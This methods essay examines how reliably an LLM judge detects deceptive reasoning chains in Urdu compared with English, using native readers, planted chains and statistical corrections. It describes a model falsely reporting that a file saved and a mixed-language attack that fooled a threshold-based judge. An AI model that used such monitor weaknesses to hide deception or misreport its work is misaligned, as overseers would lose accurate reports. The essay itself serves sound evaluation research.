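KC combines accuracy and consistency into a reliability score, with penalties for bias, and reports a gap of "23 points" between Hindi and Swahili. The scores are 0.714 and 0.550, so the gap is 16 points, or 23% in relative terms. KC writes that accuracy understates the gap, but accuracy differs by about as much (17.5 points, or 21%). The reliability score also does not reflect the judge's greater preference for padded text in Hindi (10 of 40 verdicts) than in English (3 of 40), because the penalty applies only when the judge prefers padded text in more than half of its verdicts.

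KC acknowledges that ten texts per language are too few for stable estimates. Each text appears in ten pairs, so two or three odd Swahili texts could account for a good part of the drop. The results also come from a single small judge, so they are weak evidence of how a much stronger one would do in Swahili.

### Whether the damage worked

KC treats the undamaged text as better, but that holds only if the program damaged the copy. To delete names, the program looks for capitalised or name-like words, but the scripts used for Hindi, Arabic and Urdu have no capitals. If the program finds nothing to delete, the two texts are identical and neither answer is right. A judge that always picks the first text would then score 50% on that pair and count as inconsistent.

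This flaw can't explain the Swahili result, because Swahili uses the Latin alphabet. It would lower the scores for Hindi and Arabic, so the judge may be better in those languages than the table suggests. For Urdu, a team would also have to check that the program recognises the Urdu full stop (۔) and Urdu digits. No program can shuffle the sentences of a one-sentence text.

A test for a judge of reasoning should damage the logic. *C2-Faith* (2026) starts from chains in which every step is correct and replaces one step near the middle with a plausible rewrite that doesn't follow. All three judges caught 79.8% of these changes. *FaithformBench* (2026) also checks whether the altered steps are invalid. Its panel of language models judged that 97.8% of 12,784 were. In seven of the nine cases where a human checker disagreed with the panel, the human judged the step invalid and the panel did not.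 That is reassuring, but a model that writes convincing bad steps in English may write nonsense in Urdu, which even a poor judge would spot.

Native speakers can suggest test errors that an English-centric judge is more likely to miss. In *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026), native speakers annotated Urdu stories written by language models and found fluent text with errors in features that English lacks, such as the ergative marker *ne* and gender agreement. Some stories also turned a father's sister (*phuphī*) into a mother's sister (*khāla*), both of whom are "aunt" in English. Making the same swap in a chain of reasoning about inheritance could change who is entitled to what. A judge that detects a changed number but misses this swap may be relying on something close to an English translation.

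### MM-Eval and a later benchmark

A ready-made set of pairs saves a team from making its own. *MM-Eval*, by Son and colleagues, has 4,981 pairs in 18 languages, besides the reading tests in 122 languages that they used to compare scores. The judge must choose the better of two responses in these five areas:

| Area | Languages | The worse response |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11 | A maths solution with a wrong answer |
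| Chat | 7 | A reply that people ranked lower |
| Linguistics | 6 | A wrong answer about rhymes, homophones or alphabetical order |
| Language hallucination | 7 | A reply with stray words from other languages |
| Safety | 10 | An unsafe answer, as against a refusal |

Son and colleagues tested twelve judges and reward models and report an average accuracy of 68.9%, though the totals they list average 66.7%. Guessing would yield 50%. The reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, at 76.2%, and GPT-4 scored 74.6%. All of these models are now old.

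In low-resource languages, accuracy was 12.8% lower than in English on linguistics and 18.4% lower on safety. The safety figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4o chose the safe response only 38% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 8%, far worse than guessing. Failure to understand the text can't alone explain scores this low, so the judges must be favoring something other than safety, perhaps apparent helpfulness.

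On reasoning, the trend reversed, and judges did better in low-resource languages. Son and colleagues think the test was easier in those languages. Qwen2.5-72B wrote the solutions in every language, and its wrong solutions were more convincing in the languages it knew well. This matters for any test that uses a model's own mistakes, since a judge may score 85% in Urdu and 80% in English because the Urdu mistakes are more obvious, and then miss a well-written deceptive chain of reasoning.

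The judges' explanations also contained false claims about the tests. Prometheus 2, an open model trained to judge, gave a reading test 5 out of 5 in English and described its question as clear. It gave the same test 1 in Malayalam and described the question as unrelated to the passage. It gave a scrambled test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, where it described the question as a good match for the passage. Son and colleagues could recognise these false claims without reading Malayalam or Amharic because the tests had the same content in each language.

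*MM-Eval* also tests whether its rankings predict how useful a reward model is. Five reward models each picked the best of 32 answers to competition maths problems in several languages. The models that ranked higher on *MM-Eval* picked better answers, while rankings from the English RewardBench and its translated version predicted almost nothing about the quality of the answers picked. With only five models, this evidence is suggestive at best.

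Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, extended two English test sets for judges to Spanish and Basque. Small models that they trained on the same kind of task as the test did about as well as commercial models, but on other kinds of task the small models did worse than larger models without such training. A judge that passes a Basque test of one task may therefore fail on another, and a good score on *MM-Eval* would not show that a judge can score deception reliably.

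### Asking the judge what the text means

Comprehension questions test the judge's reading separately from its scoring. Belebele, the human-translated reading test used for *MM-Eval*'s 122-language comparison, includes Urdu, so a team can compare the judge's comprehension in English and Urdu on the same questions. Its passages aren't reasoning chains, so a native speaker could write better questions about a few dozen of the team's own chains, such as whether the writer has checked that the file saved or only presumes so, and who the pronoun *unhoṅ* refers to.

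Wrong answers would show that the judge misreads Urdu and roughly where it does so. Right answers are weaker evidence that it reads Urdu well, because asking whether the writer is sure draws attention to *ho gī*, and the judge may overlook it when scoring a long chain of reasoning.

Grammar questions are harder for a model to answer just by recognizing a few nouns. Burkert and colleagues had linguists write sentences that depend on rules English doesn't have. Models that translated competently often scored close to chance on them, and some did worse when allowed to reason first. But a low score doesn't prove that a judge misjudges reasoning, because a judge, like many readers, can follow an argument without noticing a wrong suffix.

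Back-translation requires less help. The team gives the judge an English text to translate into Urdu, has it translate the result back in a fresh conversation, and compares the two English versions. If a hedge or a negation has disappeared, the judge lost it while writing Urdu or while reading it. Even if everything survives, the Urdu may be bad, because a model can write stiff, word-for-word Urdu and then easily translate it back. Burkert and colleagues note that critics have long made this objection, although earlier research found that round-trip quality correlates with the quality of the one-way translation.

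### Judging a translation instead

A team can also have the judge score each Urdu chain and then its English translation. If the inheritance chain gets a 7 in Urdu and a 3 in English, the language has affected the score. Kara-Isitt and colleagues used this method on social media posts.

How to interpret the difference between the Urdu and English scores depends on who translated the chain. If the judge translated it, it can carry a misreading into the English, and the two scores will agree because both reflect the same mistake. If a good human translator did, a large difference points to the judge's handling of Urdu. But the translator may have repaired a broken sentence that deserved a low mark, and will have translated both *phuphī* (father's sister) and *khāla* (mother's sister) as "aunt".

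Judges can agree less with human ratings when they translate a text into English before scoring it. Mehrabi and colleagues compared judges' scores with human ratings of machine translations, many involving African languages. Averaged over the four judges, the correlation was about 0.37 when the judge read the original text with English instructions and 0.27 when it translated the text into English first. The test was unfavourable to translating because people were rating the wording, which translating into English changes. Translating first could work better for reasoning, where the argument matters more than the wording, but Mehrabi and colleagues had no human ratings for reasoning in low-resource languages.

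### Planted chains

None of the tests so far measures whether the judge can tell deception from honesty in Urdu. To test this, native writers can produce chains with known labels, for example 50 deceptive and 50 honest ones, in the style of the model under test. The team then mixes these chains into the judge's normal work. The judge's verdicts on them give its sensitivity and specificity in Urdu, and its verdicts on English counterparts give both measures for English.

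The honest chains need to be difficult, or specificity will look too good. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) does not label a response deceptive merely because the reasoning reaches one factual answer and the output gives another, or because the model changes its mind. Its rubric requires further evidence that the model meant to mislead. By this rule, the inheritance chain is not deceptive. A planted set should include several chains like it, along with Urdu hedges, quoted opinions and plain arithmetic mistakes.

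The deceptive chains must contain signs of deception that a reader could detect. When Velutharambath and colleagues asked people to argue for things they didn't believe, the resulting texts contained almost no such signs. A judge that fails to flag one of these texts hasn't misread it. A fairer test case pairs a chain that records a failed save with an answer that reports success.

A second native speaker should label the planted chains without seeing the writers' labels, since a lie that seems obvious to its writer may not be obvious to others. A flaw that is harder to remove is that people may write tidier and more blatant deception than models do, which would make the judge's measured sensitivity too high.

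### Blind scoring by native readers

Having Urdu readers score the model's real chains avoids that problem. They apply the judge's rubric to the original text, without seeing the judge's scores or knowing what result the team expects. Only this test measures the judge's errors on the chains behind the 18% figure. It also catches problems that nobody thought to plant.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) examines Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, and compares how LLM judges and native speakers scored text from several models. Their scores correlated at 0.46 on grammar and 0.33 on coherence, but only 0.16 on whether the text was proper Bashkir, and chance could explain that last correlation. The native speakers' average scores for the models ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while the judges' ranged from 1.89 to 2.89.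 On whether the text was proper Bashkir, the judges also scored a basic GPT-2 model above a much larger Russian one, and the native speakers did the reverse.

Readers can all miss the same error too, especially if they come from the same city or lack subject knowledge. In the inheritance chain, a fluent reader who doesn't know inheritance law might accept a false rule. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends that researchers report their readers' language competence and expertise, and how they chose them.

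### Why a panel of judges is weak evidence

LLM judges' errors aren't independent, so a team without native readers gets less assurance from a majority vote than the judges' individual error rates suggest. If three judges were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in only 1 in 1,000 cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examines multiple-choice answers from hundreds of models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

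Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five small open models, each run with two prompts, judged English pairs with known answers. The ten resulting judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a set of safety questions, the three averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was 68% accurate.

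The effective number describes how precisely a panel measures an average. It doesn't mean that 1.4 judges would do as well as three. The majority vote of the three strong models was still right on 93% of the general pairs. Adding five small open models to a panel of six strong ones made the errors more varied and raised the majority's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, slightly below the three-model panel's 93%. Hossain and colleagues didn't find the cause of the shared errors. Strong judges from different companies shared about as many errors as strong judges from the same company.

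A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares LLM judges with cheaper models that apply rubrics and finds that both kinds make mistakes on the same cases. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one cheaper model's confident errors, even when explicitly told to watch for negation and for how far a statement applies.

These studies don't measure shared errors in Urdu, where they could well be worse. There is little Urdu on the web, so developers probably train on many of the same pages. If three judges all take *nazdīk* to mean "near" where it means "in the opinion of", they will agree that a chain never mentions the professor's opinion. Judges also share biases in favor of some languages. Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all their judges gave some of their highest scores in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic.

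Disagreement between judges is more useful than agreement. If two judges label the same Urdu chain differently, at least one is wrong, so the team knows to send that chain to a reader first.

### Where the 18% came from

The hypothetical team now wants to know why its judge flagged 18% of the Urdu chains and 9% of the English ones. The judge may have misread the Urdu, badly translated questions may have led the model to write muddled chains, or the model may actually deceive more in Urdu.

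The team hires readers who are fluent in both languages and has them score 200 chains from each, with a separate label for honest mistakes. A native writer then corrects the Urdu questions, the model answers them again, and the judge and the readers score the new chains. Suppose these are the shares they mark as deceptive:

| | Judge | Native readers |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu, original questions | 18% | 10% |
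| Urdu, corrected questions | 16% | 7% |
| English | 9% | 5% |

Blind scoring shows whether a judge is misreading the language or the translation is bad. The judge found deception in 18% of the Urdu chains, while the readers found it in 10%. Both scored the same chains from the original Urdu questions, so the translation can't explain the difference. The judge overstated deception by eight points in Urdu and four in English, which accounts for four points of the nine-point gap between the two languages.

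When the questions were corrected and the readers and rubric stayed the same, the readers' figure fell from 10% to 7%, so mistranslated questions account for another three points. The judge's figure was not a reliable measure of this effect. It fell by only two points because most of the judge's flags were false alarms, and the team might have concluded from it that the translation hardly mattered.

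The readers' figures, 7% in Urdu and 5% in English, differ by two percentage points. Only this part of the gap could reflect the model's behaviour, and it amounts to 14 chains against 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. The team would need many more chains to find out whether it is real.

The tests that take less work would have explained part of this earlier. Planted chains could have revealed the judge's false alarms before the model answered any questions, but they wouldn't have exposed the bad translation, because the native speakers who write them don't work from the translated questions. Scoring parallel content might have shown that the judge was harsher in Urdu. A panel of three judges might well have agreed on the same 18% figure.

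If the readers had instead found 16% in Urdu on the corrected questions and 5% in English, neither the judge nor the translation could explain the difference, and the team would have good evidence that the model's Urdu reasoning is more deceptive by this rubric. To show that the model misleads people and doesn't just write suspicious-looking Urdu, the team could use tasks where anyone can check the outcome, such as whether a file saved, and compare the outcome with what the model told the user.

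## Whether anything can replace native readers

The case for native readers consists of three premises and a conclusion:

1. A judge's errors differ between languages.
2. Its accuracy in English does not reveal those differences.
3. Automatic checks do not detect all of its errors.
4. Therefore, a claim about Urdu text needs Urdu readers.

The first premise has good support. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), five researchers rated answers to factual questions in six languages without seeing the judge's verdicts. On one set of questions, the judge accepted as many answers as the researchers did in English and Korean, but its acceptance rate was 11.3 percentage points lower than theirs in Chinese and 14.0 points lower in Hindi. With about 50 answers per language, the Hindi gap is about seven answers. The models also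 often replied in a language other than the one requested, so some of the "Hindi" answers were presumably not in Hindi. Still, the amount of training text would not have led one to expect the judge to match the researchers' acceptance rate more closely in Korean than in Chinese.

A judge that can't follow an argument in English is unlikely to follow it in Urdu, so an English test can help reject bad judges. It doesn't show how much worse a good judge gets in Urdu. Advice about prompts may not carry over to low-resource languages either. Mehrabi and colleagues ranked prompts by the scores they produced for translations. Pairs of judges agreed moderately on the ranking in high-resource languages (a correlation of 0.46) and hardly at all in low-resource ones (0.04).

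The automatic tests in the previous section all miss an error that the judge makes consistently, so the third premise follows. But the conclusion is a little too strong, because the premises show that the team needs correct labels for Urdu text, and native readers are only one source of them.

### Claims that need no reader, or seem to

Evaluators can check some outcomes without reading Urdu. They can use an answer key to check a model's final answer to an Urdu maths problem, or a server log to check whether a file saved.

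Deception also depends on what the model told the user. If the file is missing, "the file has saved" is false, while "the file has presumably saved" may be an honest guess, and in Urdu the only difference can be *ho gī*. The team could avoid this problem by making the model also report "saved" or "not saved" in a fixed field, which a program can compare with the log. This is a sound test of whether the model misreports, and probably the best option for a team with no native readers, but it doesn't check the Urdu prose.

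Many studies only need to rank models, but a judge can be trusted to do that only if it makes errors at similar rates for every model. GPT-4 ranked models in Indian languages much as readers did, even where many of its individual verdicts were wrong. However, a judge's error rates can differ between models even within one language. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measures a judge's quality with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, and a correction that used one set of error rates for both models confidently picked the wrong model as the better one.

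The invented team isn't ranking models anyway, but comparing one model's reasoning in two languages.

### Judges against hurried annotators

People make mistakes too, and a strong LLM judge may read more carefully than someone paid by the item. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) offers decent evidence for this in translation. It compared Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of translations with native speakers' ratings in five languages. The correlations were above 0.86 in French and Indonesian and at least 0.73 in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. Ratings from two human annotators using the same method typically correlate at about 0.48.

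The 0.48 figure comes from other research, though, and correlations rise when the texts vary more in quality. A high correlation also doesn't show where the judge would separate a 6 from a 7.

There is less evidence for reasoning. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) had native speakers of Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam check a judge on 50 maths examples per language. They solved each problem themselves, then decided whether the model's reasoning fit the category "Lost in Translation". The study concludes that the judge was reasonably reliable, even in Malayalam. The annotators were computer science students with strong school maths, so they were well suited to this task. However, the task did not require them to decide whether a writer was being candid.

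Even if an LLM judge reads Urdu better than hurried annotators, researchers can only show this by comparing both with careful readings by people who had enough time. Native readers are therefore still needed, and the problem of hurried annotation is a reason to pay them properly and use more than one.

### Cost and scarcity

Having a native reader check the Urdu reasoning chains takes a modest amount of time. If a chain takes five minutes to read, 200 chains take about 17 hours. Finding a reader who also knows inheritance law would take longer.

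Native readers of other languages are much harder to find. None of the 33 papers covered by *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* used a judge on an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language, and the only sub-Saharan African languages were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba. A team that can't find a reader may have to use a judge, but the lack of readers doesn't make the judge more accurate. The team can still report that the judge flagged 18% of the reasoning chains, as long as it doesn't call that the rate of deception.

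### Judging a translation

The cheapest substitute is to translate the text and score the translation. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* compared scores for responses in their original language with scores for their English translations. The distributions were close for most high- and mid-resource languages but differed somewhat in Zulu, the lowest-resource language in the study. Even where the distributions were close, both sets of scores could be wrong.

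Round-trip translation also lets judges read only English. In the test by Burkert and colleagues, agreement between the judges on the harder sentences varied with the language in between:

| Language | Krippendorff's alpha | Pairs of judges giving the same score |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.67 | 77% |
| French | 0.67 | 76% |
| Assamese | 0.79 | 59% |
| Guarani | 0.85 | 67% |
| Dzongkha | 0.90 | 68% |

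The judges' agreement, as measured by alpha, was highest in the languages with the least text, even though they gave identical scores less often there. This is probably because translations into Dzongkha range from useless to good, and the judges can easily agree on which is which. Their agreement can't show whether the Dzongkha itself was good.

In tests by Mehrabi and colleagues, translating first also lowered judges' agreement with human raters. A team would need native readers to find out whether the same is true for Urdu reasoning.

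### Judges trained for the language

Hercule is the most relevant trained judge because it covers Urdu. Doddapaneni and colleagues (2025) built it by training a small Llama model to score text in Bengali, German, French, Hindi, Telugu and Urdu. According to the survey, Hercule usually beat much larger models without this training, and a separate judge for each language did better than one judge for all six.

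Hercule's kappas measure its agreement with GPT-4o. They were 0.69 to 0.75 with a reference answer and 0.63 to 0.68 without one, but a judge that copied GPT-4o's mistakes in Urdu would also score well. Hercule's correlation with human scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.78, and those results also relied on reference answers, which a rubric for deception doesn't have.

M-Prometheus was trained to cover more languages, but language still had a statistically significant effect on its scores, as it did for the other seven judges in the main tests by Zhou and colleagues.

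Zhang and colleagues trained a judge, DIBJudge, to resist the preference for machine-translated wording. Training splits the judge's internal representation of a text into two parts. One part produces the verdict. The other learns how close the text is to English inside the model and how predictable it is from an English translation. Zhang and colleagues had linked both features to the preference. A penalty for overlap between the two parts is meant to keep those features out of the verdict.

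DIBJudge reportedly reduces the bias towards translated wording substantially and does better than strong alternatives on multilingual tests. It seems a sensible fix for this bias. However, those tests measure accuracy at choosing the better response, which can stay high while scores in one language drift upwards. A judge without this bias can still misread a hedge.

### Judges that learn from their own disagreements

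Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, use inconsistency between languages to improve a judge. Their method, SEMJ, has the judge translate an item into several languages and give a verdict with reasons in each. If too few verdicts match, the judge sees all the verdicts and reasons and tries again, for up to three rounds.

They tested it on answers that were correct half the time, so guessing would score 50%. These are the accuracies for Qwen2.5 7B:

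| Test | Judge alone | Majority vote across languages | SEMJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X (common sense) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 72.9% |
| XStoryCloze (stories) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| MMLU-ProX (knowledge) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 60.3% |

SEMJ improved accuracy on every test. It also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on XCOPA from 85.5% to 88.6%, with larger gains in low- and mid-resource languages. Voting across languages was much less dependable, and on two tests it lowered the judge's accuracy to about chance. Different models also share so many errors that Hossain and colleagues got little more information from a panel of three strong judges than from one.

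The accuracy gains are better evidence that verdicts in different languages contain complementary information than Fu and Lu's argument that at least one of the verdicts is usually right. That argument is weak for yes-or-no verdicts, because one verdict has to be right whenever two languages disagree, and four coin tosses would include the right answer 94% of the time.

The method is least useful where the judge is consistently wrong. When at least three quarters of the verdicts already matched, another round changed 5.7% of them and corrected only 3.0%, so nearly half of the changes apparently did harm. Rounds after the third kept raising consistency while accuracy fell. The gains all concern whether an answer is correct, which can be checked against an answer key. No native reader of Urdu or any other language checked the judge's assessments of candour.

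### A separate threshold for each language

If a judge scores Urdu higher than English, the team could set a higher threshold for Urdu, but its software would have to identify the language of each text. Zhou and colleagues tested this approach with Skywork-LLaMA-8B, setting separate thresholds for English and Hindi so that half the responses in each language passed. They then wrapped Hindi content in English. A standard language identifier labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English, so the more lenient English threshold applied to them, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

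They built those prompts as an attack, and an Urdu chain with a few English terms would be easier to identify. But Roman Urdu mixed with English is ordinary writing in Pakistan. Mixed text may also be harder to judge. In the six-language study of factual answers, the judge agreed with people on 81.5% of answers in the requested language and 70.2% of mixed ones.

If a team measuring deception sets the Urdu threshold so that the judge flags the same share of chains as in English, the two rates will match even if the model deceives more often in one language. To set the threshold by accuracy instead, the team needs Urdu chains with correct labels.

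### Correcting the judge with a small sample

A judge and a reader can divide the work. The judge labels thousands of chains, the reader labels a few hundred of them, and the team uses her labels to correct the judge's total. The oldest method takes the formula for the rate a judge reports and solves it for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

estimated true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

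In the earlier hypothetical example, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80 in Urdu, and it reported deception in 22.5% of chains:

(0.225 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.025 / 0.50 = 5%

That recovers the true rate exactly, but only because the example supplies the exact error rates. A real team has to estimate them, and small mistakes matter a great deal. If the reader checks 100 honest chains and the judge passes 80 of them, the judge's true specificity could be anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.88. Here is what the formula gives across that range:

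| Specificity | Estimated rate of deception |
|---|---|
| 0.72 | Below zero, reported as 0% |
| 0.80 | 5.0% |
| 0.85 | 13.6% |
| 0.88 | 18.1% |

Even 1,000 honest chains would leave a range from 0% to about 9.5%. Sensitivity matters less here because so few chains are deceptive. Any sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.90 would give an estimate between 3.6% and 8.3%.

The team also can't use the judge's English error rates to correct the Urdu figure. With the English sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95, the correction would change the Urdu figure from 22.5% to 20.6%, while the English figure would correctly fall to 5%. This would widen the false gap between the languages from about 13 points to about 16.

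The formula also cannot help when a judge flags nothing, as happened with one batch in *Catching One in Five*, because there are no flags to correct.

### When reading alone is better

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen formula to LLM judges and add an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both error rates. They also ask whether it would be better to ignore the judge and count only the reader's labels.

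For the invented Urdu judge, the reader's own count would clearly give a more precise estimate than the corrected judge. A random sample of 105 chains would contain about 100 honest chains and 5 deceptive ones. The reader's count of 5 out of 105 gives an interval of roughly 2% to 11% for the share of deceptive chains. Using the same readings to correct the judge gives roughly 0% to 18%, even with an unlimited number of judged chains. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, the team would have to read about 14 times as many chains for the corrected estimate to be as precise as the reader's count.

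With a better judge, one with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the corrected figure would need only about 37% as many readings as the reader's count. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the judge to help at all, and at least about 96% when the true rate is 5%.

None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met their condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. In the Chatbot Arena tests, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

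*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula in more favourable conditions. A judge decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On pairs with known labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The study calculated an interval by repeating the correction 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates. It explicitly assumes that the judge's error rates are constant across all the pairs. An Urdu study would need that assumption to hold for every topic and model it covers.

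### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a newer way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. It takes the judge's rate on the large set and adds the average difference between the reader and the judge on a random sample that both have labelled:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (reader's rate − judge's rate on the shared sample)

Suppose the judge flags 22.5% of 1,000 Urdu chains. On another 200 chains, it flags 24% and the reader finds deception in 6%. The estimate is 22.5% + (6% − 24%), or 4.5%.

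A bad judge can make this estimate less precise than the reader's own 6%. A refinement called PPI++ therefore starts from the reader's rate and uses the judge only as much as it deserves:

estimate = reader's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the shared sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the reader's. For the invented Urdu judge, the best weight is about 0.11, so the estimate is 6% + 0.11 × (22.5% − 24%), or about 5.8%. The judge's 1,000 extra verdicts narrow the interval by only about 3%. A judge with 0.90 sensitivity and 0.99 specificity would narrow it by more than a third.

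*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* both cover correcting LLM judges in this way. In the second paper's simulations, PPI++ stayed fairly stable as the judge got worse, while the Rogan-Gladen estimate became erratic. When the Rogan-Gladen correction used error rates from a model much harder to judge, it gave worse results than no correction.

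Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the chains in question. If deception is more common in the sample than in the full set, the estimate will be biased, as Lee and colleagues show. The Rogan-Gladen formula still works when the rates differ, so a team can use it with planted chains, half of them deceptive, but must then assume that the judge treats planted chains like real ones. For a team with one reader and a mediocre judge, PPI++ on a random sample looks safer, because even a useless judge would do little harm to the estimate.

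### What a paper should report for each language

The survey ends with a checklist for papers that use LLM judges. It covers whether the researchers validated the judge in each language, whether the paper states which languages they left out, and whether people evaluated at least part of the data. It also includes confidence estimates for each language, along with the readers' language competence, expertise, pay and conflicts of interest.

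Those are good questions, but the checklist doesn't ask for sensitivity and specificity, so a paper could satisfy it with a single agreement figure. Using the table from the first comparison with a reader, the invented team could report this for Urdu:

| Item | Entry for Urdu |
|---|---|
| Who read | One first-language reader from Lahore, paid by the hour, with no training in inheritance law |
| What she read | The original Urdu, with the judge's rubric and without its scores |
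| How many texts | 200 of 1,000 chains, drawn at random |
| Agreement between readers | Not measured |
| Sensitivity | 14 of 20, or 70% (interval 46% to 88%) |
| Specificity | 158 of 180, or 88% (82% to 92%) |
| Chains the judge flagged | 18% of 1,000 |
| Deception according to the reader | 10% of 200 (6% to 15%) |
| Judge's rate after Rogan-Gladen correction | 10% (about 1% to 20%) |

The 10% deception rate found by the Urdu reader belongs in the abstract, because it is more precise than the corrected figure and doesn't depend on the judge. The paper should report the same figures for English, using English readers and the same rubric. It also needs a confidence interval for the difference, since its main claim compares the two languages. If readers find deception in 10% of 200 Urdu chains and 5% of 200 English ones, the gap is five percentage points, with an interval from about zero to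 ten.
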